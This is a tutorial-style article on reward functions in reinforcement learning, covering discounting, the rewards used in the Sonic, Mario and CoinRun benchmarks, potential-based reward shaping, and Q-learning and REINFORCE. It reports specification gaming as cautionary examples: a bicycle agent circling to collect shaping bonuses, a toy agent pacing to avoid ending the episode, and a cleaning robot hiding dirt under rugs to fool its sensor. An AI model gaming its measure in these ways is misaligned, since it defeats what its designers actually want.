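# Reward functions as measures of success in reinforcement learning

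## Agent, environment and reward: the parts of the learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by attempting it many times and receiving a number that measures how well each attempt went. Researchers have used it to train programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, to control robots, and more recently to train language models. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the field's standard textbook, single out two features: the learner has to find good actions by trying them, and an action may lead to reward only many steps later. Supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, uses examples that a person has labelled with the correct answer, whereas a reward measures how good the program's action was without showing what it should have done instead.

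The reward function is the rule that turns a program's behaviour into a numerical reward, and someone has to write it. A designer who wants a program to finish a level of a video game has to express that goal as a rule, such as one that gives a reward when the program reaches the end. A learning algorithm then changes the program to increase the reward it receives. The reward records that an attempt went well, but not why a particular jump helped or why anyone wanted the level finished.

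### A level with five squares

The agent is the program that is trained to choose actions. The environment is everything the agent acts on, both the game and the code wrapped around it.

A very small game, for example, has five squares in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts on square 0 and can step left or right (a step left from square 0 leaves it where it is). Stepping onto the flag on square 4 gives a reward of 10 and ends the attempt, and every other step gives a reward of 0.

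In one turn of the loop, the agent receives the observation "square 0" and picks the action "right". The environment moves it to square 1 and returns a reward of 0 along with the new observation, "square 1". The agent then picks its next action. A perfect run takes four turns, with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10.

The number of the square here is the state, a description of the situation that suffices to predict what can happen next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, requires the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. This is the Markov property, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. This property fails easily. In an example from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), an agent earns its reward at an office only if it has already collected coffee, so its position alone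 does not determine the next reward. An observation can also contain less than the full state. For example, a single video frame can show a ball but not which way it is moving.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it can involve chance. "Always move right" is a policy, and so is "flip a coin on every square". The probability that policy π picks action a in state s is written π(a|s). An episode is one attempt, from the start of the level to its end or a time limit. The environment then puts the agent back on square 0.

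### Return, discounting and value

A single reward says little about a whole attempt, so the theory adds rewards up. The return from time t onward is

G_t = r_(t+1) + γ r_(t+2) + γ² r_(t+3) + ...

where r_(t+1) is the reward for the next step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. The same sum has a shorter form, G_t = r_(t+1) + γ G_(t+1): the return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state.

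The value of a state under a policy is the expected return when the agent starts in that state and follows the policy. If γ = 0.9 and the agent always steps right, the value of square 3 is 10, because the next step gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. From square 2, the next step gives a reward of 0 and leads to square 3, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the same way, the value of square 1 is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the value of square 0 is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The table compares these values with those of two worse policies, assuming no time limit.

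| Square | Always right | One step left, then always right | Coin flip on every square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 6.56 | 3.36 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.29 | 4.72 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 7.12 |

No policy has a higher expected return than "always right". An episode gives a reward of 10 once or not at all. If the agent reaches the flag on its nth step, its return is 10 × 0.9^(n−1), which shrinks as n grows. The smallest possible n is the distance to the flag, and only an agent that steps right every time achieves it. A policy is optimal when its expected return from every state is at least as high as every other policy's. A problem with finitely many states and actions always has at least one optimal policy, and here there is exactly one.

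Squares 0, 1 and 2 show the difference between reward and value. Moving left or right from any of them gives an immediate reward of 0, but the values rise towards the flag, so only the values give a reason to prefer one direction. The environment supplies rewards directly, but the learning algorithm has to estimate values from experience. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, so reward and value would no longer differ, and left and right would tie on those three squares.

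Setting γ to 1 causes a different problem, which Sutton and Barto pose as an exercise. A designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that it never gets any better at escaping. What went wrong? The return is 1 whether the escape takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the designer has not asked for speed. The five-square level behaves the same way: with γ = 1 and no time limit, the coin-flipper reaches the flag sooner or later and collects its 10, exactly as "always right" does. So the discount factor, which looks like bookkeeping, carries part of what the designer wants. (For mazes the textbook mentions another common choice, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape.)

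How an episode ends also affects what the agent learns. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes termination, where the agent has reached a final state and can earn no more reward, from truncation, where a time limit ends the episode. In its example of a race, if the finish line terminates the episode, a car that crosses it on course for a crash loses no reward, because the episode ends before the crash. If the episode is truncated there instead, the learning algorithm estimates the reward the car would have gone on to earn, and the agent learns to drive as if the race continued.

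### Origins of the formalism

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function and usually a discount factor. The American mathematician Richard Bellman introduced the idea in 1957 as part of the study of how best to control a system over time. The Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Ronald Howard, who had been working on catalogue mailings for the retailer Sears, added a method for finding optimal policies in 1960. Very little of this work was about learning, since the methods generally assumed that the rules of the system were already known.

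The idea of learning by trial and error came from psychology. Edward Thorndike's "Law of Effect" of 1911 held that animals come to repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine in 1948, and in the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, adding or removing coloured beads after each game. The two lines of work came together slowly. John Andreae described a learning machine in terms of MDPs in 1969, but Chris Watkins's treatment of 1989 was the one that caught on. Sutton and Barto's textbook, first published in 1998 and revised in 2018, gave the combined field its common vocabulary. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers methods from small tables of values to language models that reason, still uses s, a, r, π and γ for state, action, reward, policy and discount factor.

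### Where the reward function sits

In practice the reward function is a piece of code. Gymnasium, the library that Towers and colleagues describe, is the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym, which became the usual way of connecting agents to environments after 2016. It reduces the loop to two commands. `reset` starts an episode. `step` carries out one action and returns the new observation and the reward, and it is the only way to move the simulation forward. For the five-square level the reward function could read:

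```python
def reward(state, action, next_state):
    return 10 if next_state == 4 else 0
```

In a real game, the condition for giving a reward takes more work to program. Developers who adapt a game for training often write code that reads the player's position or score from the game's memory and calculates the reward from it.

The agent normally receives the reward function's output but not its code. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that artificial agents have no inherent sense of reward, so somebody must program the reward function, even for a robot in the physical world. The usual practice is then to give it to the agent as a black box. The agent can find out how much reward it gets in the current situation, but not which ideas the programmer had in mind. They think this is wasteful, and propose writing rewards in a form whose structure the agent can use, so that it can learn, for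 example, that delivering coffee has two stages. The theory allows this. Sutton and Barto place the reward computation outside the agent because the agent must not be able to change it at will, but they add that the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. By the same rule, a robot's own motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment.

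The arrangement has carried over to current models. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides 17 tasks, built on Gymnasium, for models that take in both images and text. In a maze task, the model sees a picture, replies with a command such as a move in some direction, and gets back a new picture and a line of text, such as a message that the move was out of bounds. When the model issues the stop command, the environment ends the episode and returns a reward that records only success or failure. Before each move, the model reads the instructions, pictures, past actions and text feedback, but no reward.

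### What the number stands for

The learning algorithm works on states, actions and numbers, and the numbers have no labels. A 10 could mean a flag, and a 1 could mean a won game of chess, a can that a robot has picked up, or a program that has passed its tests. Anyone who swapped one task for another with the same structure and the same payoffs would leave every calculation above unchanged. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, make a related separation between the world an agent acts in and the task somebody lays over it: one maze can serve for finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps, depending on what the reward function pays for. (Whether every goal fits into a number of this kind is a further question.)

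The size of the number is arbitrary as well. If the flag gave a reward of 1 instead of 10, every value in the table would be a tenth as large and the best policy would stay the same. Adding a constant to every reward, however, can change the best policy when the task ends at the flag. If the constant were 2, the flag would give 12 and any other step would give 2. An agent that wandered forever without touching the flag would then collect 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 and so on, which comes to 20, so the best policy would be to stay off the flag. In a task that never ends, the same addition would raise all values equally and leave the best policy unchanged.

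Four things are easy to run together at this point: the reward, the game's score, the designer's goal and the agent's goal.

The reward is the output of the designer's code, while the score is whatever the game displays. Suppose a coin on square 2 adds 100 points to a counter on the screen. The reward function above doesn't count the coin, so the score goes up while the reward stays at 0. A designer who bases the reward on the score may still alter the amounts. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari games, received +1 whenever the score rose and −1 whenever it fell, whatever the size of the change, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring.

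The intended goal is what the designer wants, and it exists only in the designer's head and perhaps in some notes. For the small level it might be "a program that can finish levels", which is broader than what the reward function checks. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must indicate what the designer wants accomplished. In their example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

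The textbook describes the agent's sole objective as maximising total reward. This defines the problem by fixing which policies count as better, but it does not describe what a program contains after training. A policy only has to link states to actions. For the five squares, a table with the word "right" in four cells is an optimal policy, and neither the number 10 nor the flag appears in it. An onlooker might still say that the agent is trying to reach the flag, and this description predicts every move correctly. So do "it is trying to reach square 4" and "it goes right whatever happens". On this level, all three descriptions fit the same four steps and the same return of 7.29, so we cannot use the reward to determine which goal, if any, the trained agent has.

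## Writing "reach the end of the level" as a reward function

The flag in the five-square level stands on a numbered square, so one line of code can check whether the agent has reached it. In a real game, the designer has to pick something the program can measure, such as a position or a collision with an object, and decide how much reward to give for it. In CoinRun, Sonic the Hedgehog and Super Mario Bros., a character runs from the left end of a level to the right end, but researchers have written quite different reward functions for reaching the end in each game.

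### The end of the level in three games

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers at OpenAI built to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) describes its rules. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and the obstacles in between kill on contact. The agent gets a fixed positive reward for collecting the coin and no other reward. The episode ends when the agent collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. Death carries no penalty beyond losing the chance to collect the coin.

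Sega made the Sonic games for people, so the OpenAI team that turned them into a benchmark had to build the reward from values in the games' memory. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) counts a level as complete when the player passes a certain horizontal offset, a fixed distance to the right of the start. Many Sonic levels end with a boss fight, and the team placed the offset before it because they wanted to study exploration, navigation and speed. An agent can therefore "complete" a level that a human player would call unfinished.

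The Sonic reward has two parts, a distance reward and a completion bonus. The total distance reward at any point is proportional to the player's distance from the start, so moving right adds to it and moving left subtracts from it. It is scaled to reach 9,000 at the finish line, however long the level is. The completion bonus for crossing the line would be 1,000 for an instant finish and falls steadily to zero at 4,500 timesteps, which is the time limit and about five minutes of play.

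For Super Mario Bros., many researchers use a free package whose documentation, PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, gives the reward for each step as

r = v + c + d

Here v is the change in Mario's horizontal position, c is a small negative number whenever the game's clock ticks, and d is −15 if Mario dies and 0 otherwise. The environment then clips the sum to the range from −15 to 15. The formula includes no reward for reaching the flag, which the environment reports separately, along with the coins and the game's score. According to DI-engine's *gym super mario bros*, an episode ends when Mario touches the flag, dies or runs out of time. The penalty for dying is smaller than it looks, since it equals the penalty for moving 15 units to the left. When Mario dies, he loses more reward from the distance he can no longer cover than from the penalty itself.

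The table shows what three attempts would earn in total, without discounting.

| Attempt | CoinRun | Sonic | Super Mario Bros. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still until time runs out | 0 | 0 | The clock penalty |
| Gets halfway, then dies | 0 | 4,500 | Half the level's length, less the clock penalty and 15 |
| Reaches the end after 1,000 steps | The full reward for the coin | 9,000 + 778 | The level's length, less the clock penalty |

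An agent that dies halfway through every level has achieved nothing by CoinRun's measure and nearly half of what is possible by Sonic's.

MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Supermario*, another version of Mario, leaves part of the reward design open by returning five separate numbers at each step: the distance moved, a time penalty, −25 for dying, +100 for collecting coins, and points for killing an enemy. Reaching the flag again ends the episode but earns nothing. Most learning algorithms need a single number, so someone has to choose weights for the five. With equal weights, the +100 for one coin would cancel the −25 penalties for four deaths.

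### Sparse and dense rewards

CoinRun's reward is sparse because an agent receives it at most once per level, while the Sonic and Mario rewards are dense because they change at nearly every step.

A sparse reward can stay very close to what the designer wants. It is hard to collect the coin in CoinRun without getting through the level. The trouble is that a learning algorithm can only strengthen behaviour that the agent has already tried, and until the agent finds the first coin, every attempt returns 0. Suppose a level has ten pits, and an agent that presses buttons at random clears each of them one time in ten. It will then get past all ten in one attempt out of ten billion. A reward for distance would at least separate an attempt that ends in the third pit from one that ends in the first. (CoinRun gets round this by mixing easy levels with hard ones, so that agents come across some coins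 early on.)

How well an agent learns from a reward given only for success depends on how often it succeeds before training. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained models that solve puzzles by generating a video, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else. On mazes, 1,000 steps of training raised the success rate from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting coloured dots, the model had almost no successes to learn from, and its success rate only went from 2.4% to 2.5%.

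A sparse reward may also just slow learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation, with a reward of +100 for reaching it. In one version, every other step gave −1, whichever way the agent turned the crystal. In the other, the reward also depended on the direction and size of each turn. The agent trained with the constant −1 learned more slowly but eventually performed just as well.

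Rewards described as "sparse" tend to have two properties at once, in that few actions earn a high reward and the reward arrives only at the end. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) separates the two in a task where an agent has to end up on a target, and attributes slow learning mostly to the rarity of good actions. When the target was hard to hit, small differences in the starting conditions could make learning take exponentially longer. Delaying the reward until the end slowed learning much less. On this account, a coin at the end of a long level is a problem mainly because so few sequences of button presses lead to it.

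### A level where the route goes backwards

The Sonic reward gives an agent feedback right away, but it can also reward moving in the wrong direction. In the second act of Labyrinth Zone, an underwater maze in the first Sonic game, the player runs right for a while, then has to go a long way back to the left before the route turns right again. Nichol and colleagues trace a successful run in which the total reward rises, falls during the whole leftward stretch, and takes a long time to return to its earlier peak. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds for the detour, which is 300 to 450 of the benchmark's timesteps.

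An agent that has never seen the far side of the detour has no reason to accept the loss, but even an agent that knew the whole map might not take it. Suppose the agent moves at a constant speed, gaining one point per step to the right and losing one per step to the left, and must go 150 steps left and 150 steps back before it reaches new ground. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor that the team used for PPO (a popular learning algorithm), the agent loses about 78 points on the way left, discounted to the moment it turns round. It gains about 17 on the way back, and an endless run of new ground after that would add only 5. The detour therefore totals −56, whereas standing still scores 0, so the best policy at that spot is to stop. With γ = 0.999, the same detour would be worth taking if at least 27 steps of new ground lay beyond it.

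To fix this, the team rewarded the agent only for getting further right than it had been so far in the episode. Going back no longer loses reward, so the detour in the example above now comes to about +5, which beats standing still. Nichol and colleagues report a sizable improvement for one of their algorithms, but they note that the new reward still gives no information about when or how to go back. The agent has to find that out by trying.

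The repair makes the reward depend on history. Suppose Sonic stands 2,000 points to the right of the start and takes a step worth 10. The reward is 10 if this is the furthest Sonic has been, and 0 if Sonic reached 3,000 earlier and came back, even though the screen can look exactly the same in both cases. Position alone therefore no longer has the Markov property, much as in the earlier example of the office and the coffee. A designer can restore it by adding the furthest point so far to the state.

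The repaired reward also measures something slightly different. An agent that runs to 3,000, returns to the start and waits there for the time limit gets a total of 0 under the original rule and 3,000 under the new one. The two totals agree for an agent that reaches the line.

### What discounting does to the finishing bonus

The completion bonus in Sonic is meant to make agents finish quickly. An agent that finishes the level after 1,000 timesteps receives 1,000 × (1 − 1,000/4,500), or about 778. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004, so at the start of the level the bonus is worth about 0.03. If the agent moves at an even pace, it gets 9 points for distance on the first step, more than 250 times the discounted bonus.

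Because future rewards are discounted, the bonus has a substantial effect on the agent only near the end of the level. From 100 steps away, it is still worth about 285, so it can affect how the agent plays the last stretch. Nichol and colleagues mention in a footnote that agents may not be able to make use of the bonus because of this discounting. The benchmark's official score adds up rewards without a discount, so it includes the full 778.

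Discounting still favours speed, as it did on the five squares. If the agent covers the level in 1,000 even steps, the distance rewards have a discounted total of about 900. If it takes 500 steps, the total is nearly 1,790. The discount factor thus has the effect that the designers intended for the bonus, though a reader couldn't tell this from the reward function alone.

Cobbe and colleagues chose a discount factor of γ = 0.999 for CoinRun because a good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach the coin. A coin 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at this setting, but would keep less than 1% with γ = 0.99.

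### Adding hints without changing the best policy

A designer might want both CoinRun's faithful reward and Sonic's steady guidance. The usual approach is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to a sparse one so that the agent learns faster. But the agent may then earn more from the extra rewards than from reaching the goal.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which an agent was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm gave the agent a bonus whenever it headed for the goal, while heading the other way cost it nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and no punishment on the rest. Klassen (2016)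 quotes their report of this behaviour in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

The five-square level can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every step to the right and nothing for a step to the left, with γ = 0.9 as before. An agent on square 3 can step onto the flag for 10 + 3 = 13, or it can step back to square 2 and forward again forever, which is worth 2.7 + 2.7 × 0.81 + 2.7 × 0.81² + …, or about 14.2. The best policy is now to walk to square 3 and then step back and forth without ever touching the flag. A bonus of 1 would have been harmless, but the designer would need to know the solution to be sure of that.

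In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of bonus that is safe whatever its size. The designer chooses a potential function Φ (phi), which assigns a number to each state, typically higher for states nearer the goal. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that adding F to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof takes a few lines. Consider an episode that passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on up to s_T. The extra rewards contribute this to the return:

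[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + ...

The first bracket contains γΦ(s_1), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s_1), so they cancel. The same happens to Φ(s_2) and every later term except the last. This is a telescoping sum, and what remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s_0) is left. That number depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Every policy's return from s_0 moves by the same amount, so the order of the policies stays the same. (In a task that never ends, γ^T shrinks to nothing, and the result is the same as long as Φ is bounded.)

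Klassen presents another proof, based on the Bellman equation, that shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s. Since all the actions in a state lose the same amount, the best one remains the best. The same subtraction holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that a designer cannot get this guarantee from any other form of bonus without knowing how the environment works and what it rewards.

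For the five-square level, let Φ be the number of the square, with 0 at the flag.

| Square | Φ | Extra reward, step right | Extra reward, step left | Best value before | Best value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | −1.1 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −1.2 | 10 | 7 |

Moving right is now better than moving left from the first step, even before the agent has seen the flag. Stepping from square 1 to square 0 and back earns −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.19, so the agent never gains by circling. The step onto the flag has an extra reward of −3, which offsets the extra rewards from earlier steps. With the flag's 10, that step still earns 7. Each value in the last column is the old value minus Φ, as the theorem requires.

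The condition on final states is easy to get wrong. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain the reason for it in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it on the next step. No step follows the last state, so any potential there would stay in the return. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If the designer assigns a potential of 1,000 to the first and 10 to the second, the undiscounted return is 1,000 for the worthless goal and 110 for the good one.

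Sonic's distance reward does not meet this condition. An agent that dies halfway keeps its 4,500 points, so distance is part of the goal and not merely a hint. A designer who cared only about finishing could reward reaching the end of the level and use distance as the potential. The potential could even be the furthest distance reached so far. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on all the states an agent has visited, because the terms cancel in the same way.

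### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns which policies are best, but how fast an agent improves during training depends on the potential. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. In the five-square level, every step to the right would then give a total reward of 0 and every step to the left a negative reward, so an agent could learn each move from its immediate reward. But a designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train an agent. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. Good initial estimates speed up learning, and bad ones can slow it down.

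Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to reach a goal on a small grid while seeing only a patch of squares around it. In one task, a line of deadly lava with a single gap blocked the way. They compared the plain sparse reward with two potentials, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest walkable path. They scored each version by the area under its success curve, where 1 means the agent always succeeded. In the lava task, with the larger of two fields of view, the sparse reward scored 0.56, the straight-line potential 0.45 and the shortest-path potential 0.84. The difference between the first two could easily be chance, but the shortest-path potential clearly helped. It led agents through the gap, while a straight line to the goal often runs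 into the lava.

The same shortest-path potential did worse than the sparse reward on an easier task with an ordinary wall and a smaller field of view. Three of its ten runs never learned the task, while all ten runs with the sparse reward did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus the potential gave for every step, even one that made no progress. They reversed the bonus's sign, but two of ten new runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

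They also tested the bicycle mistake directly, with a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. No agent learned either task in any of the 20 runs, and the trained agents went in loops almost every time. Agents did learn in most of the runs with the straight-line potential, which used the same distances.

The theorem does not make training safe either. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used negative potentials that rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Lava ends the episode, so its potential also had to be 0. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava therefore gave an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. The extra rewards over a whole episode have the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so the best policy still avoids the lava. But early in training, agents died in 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential,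 compared with 23% under the sparse reward.

Some designers now have AI models write the hints, and the form of the hint still matters. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that takes in images and text to supply the potential. If the model misjudges how close a state is to the goal, learning may suffer, but the best policies stay the same, even if the potential changes during training. However, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee is for a fixed potential. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) lets a language model write the extra rewards freely, so it does not claim that the best policy stays the same. Giving a milestone bonus only once stops an agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still make a worse route more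 attractive than a better one.

Finally, under the theorem, potential-based hints preserve the best policies for the original reward, whatever that reward is. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning robot in a small simulated room with four patches of dirt. The reward came from a sensor that counted the squares that did not look dirty, so the robot could raise the count by taking dirt to a bin or covering it with a rug. Osei added potential-based hints that led the robot towards the dirt and the bin. The trained robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor's count, but it had covered two patches with rugs and taken nothing to the bin.

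## How repeated attempts raise the reward without an explanation

A learning algorithm has to find a policy that earns more reward, but the reward often comes late. An agent that walks four steps to the flag gets nothing for the first three, so the algorithm has to work out how much each step contributed to the final reward of 10. Marvin Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem in 1961. Q-learning solves it with a table of estimates that it corrects after every step, while policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probability of each action.

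### Q-learning on the five squares

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989, keeps one number for every combination of state and action. Q(s, a) is the current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions after that. After each step, the algorithm corrects the estimate for the action the agent has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

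Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state it led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the same return, made one step later, with one more reward known. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

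Suppose every estimate starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the agent walks straight to the flag each time. On the first attempt, the first three steps leave the estimates unchanged, because they earn 0 and lead to squares whose estimates are also 0. The fourth step earns 10, so the estimate for "right on square 3" rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5.

On the second attempt, the step right from square 2 leads to square 3, where the best estimate is now 5. The estimate for "right on square 2" therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and the estimate for "right on square 3" moves halfway from 5 to 10, reaching 7.5. The table shows how the estimates for stepping right change over repeated attempts.

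| Successful attempts | Square 0 | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0125 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 6.04 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| In the limit | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The reward spreads backwards by one step per success, and the estimates approach the values of the policy "always right".

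Each update uses only a reward, two entries from the table and two constants, none of which explains why an action works. The 2.25 for square 2 is calculated from the 5 for square 3, and no entry records that square 3 is nearer the flag, or that there is a flag. Even a step in the wrong direction can gain value. If the agent steps left from square 3 after three successes, it lands on square 2, where the best estimate is 4.5, so "left on square 3" rises from 0 to about 2.03. The agent will still prefer "right" on square 3, but only because its value, 8.75, is higher.

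According to Royal Holloway, the University of London college where Watkins has taught, Q-learning could in principle find the best behaviour without modelling how states follow one another or what rewards to expect. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A table is impractical for a game like Sonic, where each observation is an image of 320 by 224 pixels. DQN, the Atari program, instead estimates the values with a neural network, which the proof for tables does not cover.

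### Making successful actions more likely

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient method. The agent plays a whole attempt, and the algorithm then makes each action it took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed:

θ ← θ + α G_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)

θ (theta) stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy. The last term, ∇ log π(a_t|s_t), is the direction in which a small change to those numbers most increases the probability of the chosen action.

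We can give each of the five squares a number h and let the probability of stepping right from that square be 1/(1 + e^(−h)). If every h is 0, the agent is equally likely to step left or right on every square. A step to the right adds α × G × (the probability of left) to that square's h, and a step to the left subtracts α × G × (the probability of right). Suppose α = 0.1 and the agent first succeeds by going right, left, right, right, right, right, wasting its first two steps by returning to square 0.

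| Square | Steps taken there, with the return that followed | Change in h | New probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right (5.90), right (7.29) | +0.66 | 66% |
| 1 | Left (6.56), right (8.1) | +0.08 | 52% |
| 2 | Right (9) | +0.45 | 61% |
| 3 | Right (10) | +0.50 | 62% |

One success changes REINFORCE's policy on all four squares, whereas Q-learning needed four successes for the reward to affect square 0. But REINFORCE assigns credit crudely. It strengthened the step to the left with a weight of 6.56, even though that step wasted two turns, because the agent reached the flag afterwards. On balance, "right" became slightly more likely on square 1, since the flag came sooner after the step to the right.

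In practice, the algorithm usually subtracts a baseline b from the return:

θ ← θ + α (G_t − b) ∇ log π(a_t|s_t)

A natural choice for b is the return that the agent usually gets from that state. Actions followed by a better return than usual then become more likely, and actions followed by a worse one become less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the action changes the amount of noise in each update but not the average update. The probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1, so if the algorithm pushed every action by the same constant, the pushes would cancel on average.

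### How a useless jump gets credit

Suppose the agent also decides at the start of each attempt whether to jump on the spot, and the jump has no effect. It jumps half the time. It reaches the flag in nine out of ten attempts, whether or not it jumps. For simplicity, every success has a return of 10.

With α = 0.1 and no baseline, every successful attempt that contains the jump raises the jump's h by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5. The first one raises the probability of jumping from 50% to 62%. The jump gets this credit because it came before a reward, as did the steps that mattered, and a single attempt isn't enough to tell them apart.

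Many attempts do, because successes without the jump push the other way. If the agent takes an action with probability p, the average change in that action's h per attempt is

α p (1 − p) × (average return with the action − average return without it)

For the useless jump, the two averages are equal, so the change is 0. If a jump over a pit raises the average return from 1 to 6, its average change is 0.1 × 0.25 × 5 = 0.125 per attempt, and these changes accumulate. The method can learn that attempts go better with this jump, and by how much, but the formula does not include the pit.

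A baseline reduces the effect of chance. In the useless-jump example, the random change from one attempt has a standard deviation of 0.47 without a baseline and 0.15 with b = 9. If the algorithm averages over a batch of 100 attempts before each update, both standard deviations fall by a factor of ten.

However, the pushes cancel only on average, so chance can move h away from 0, and nothing then brings it back. At a jumping probability of 62%, the average change is still 0, so the agent may keep jumping indefinitely. A trained agent can therefore have habits that never helped it.

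Even a small disadvantage works against such a habit. If the jump used up one turn, discounting would cut the return from 7.29 to 6.56 for an agent that otherwise always steps right. The average change would then be about 0.018 per attempt in favour of not jumping.

### The critic and PPO

Whole returns are noisy, so most current policy-gradient methods train a second neural network, the critic, to estimate the value of each state. The algorithm then scores an action by adding the reward to the discounted value of the next state and subtracting the value of the current one. This score estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. For the coin-flipping agent in the five-square level, the values of squares 1, 2 and 3 are 3.36, 4.72 and 7.12. A step right from square 2 therefore scores 0 + 0.9 × 7.12 − 4.72, or about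 1.69, and a step left scores about −1.69. Neither step earns a reward, but the algorithm can learn from the scores at once.

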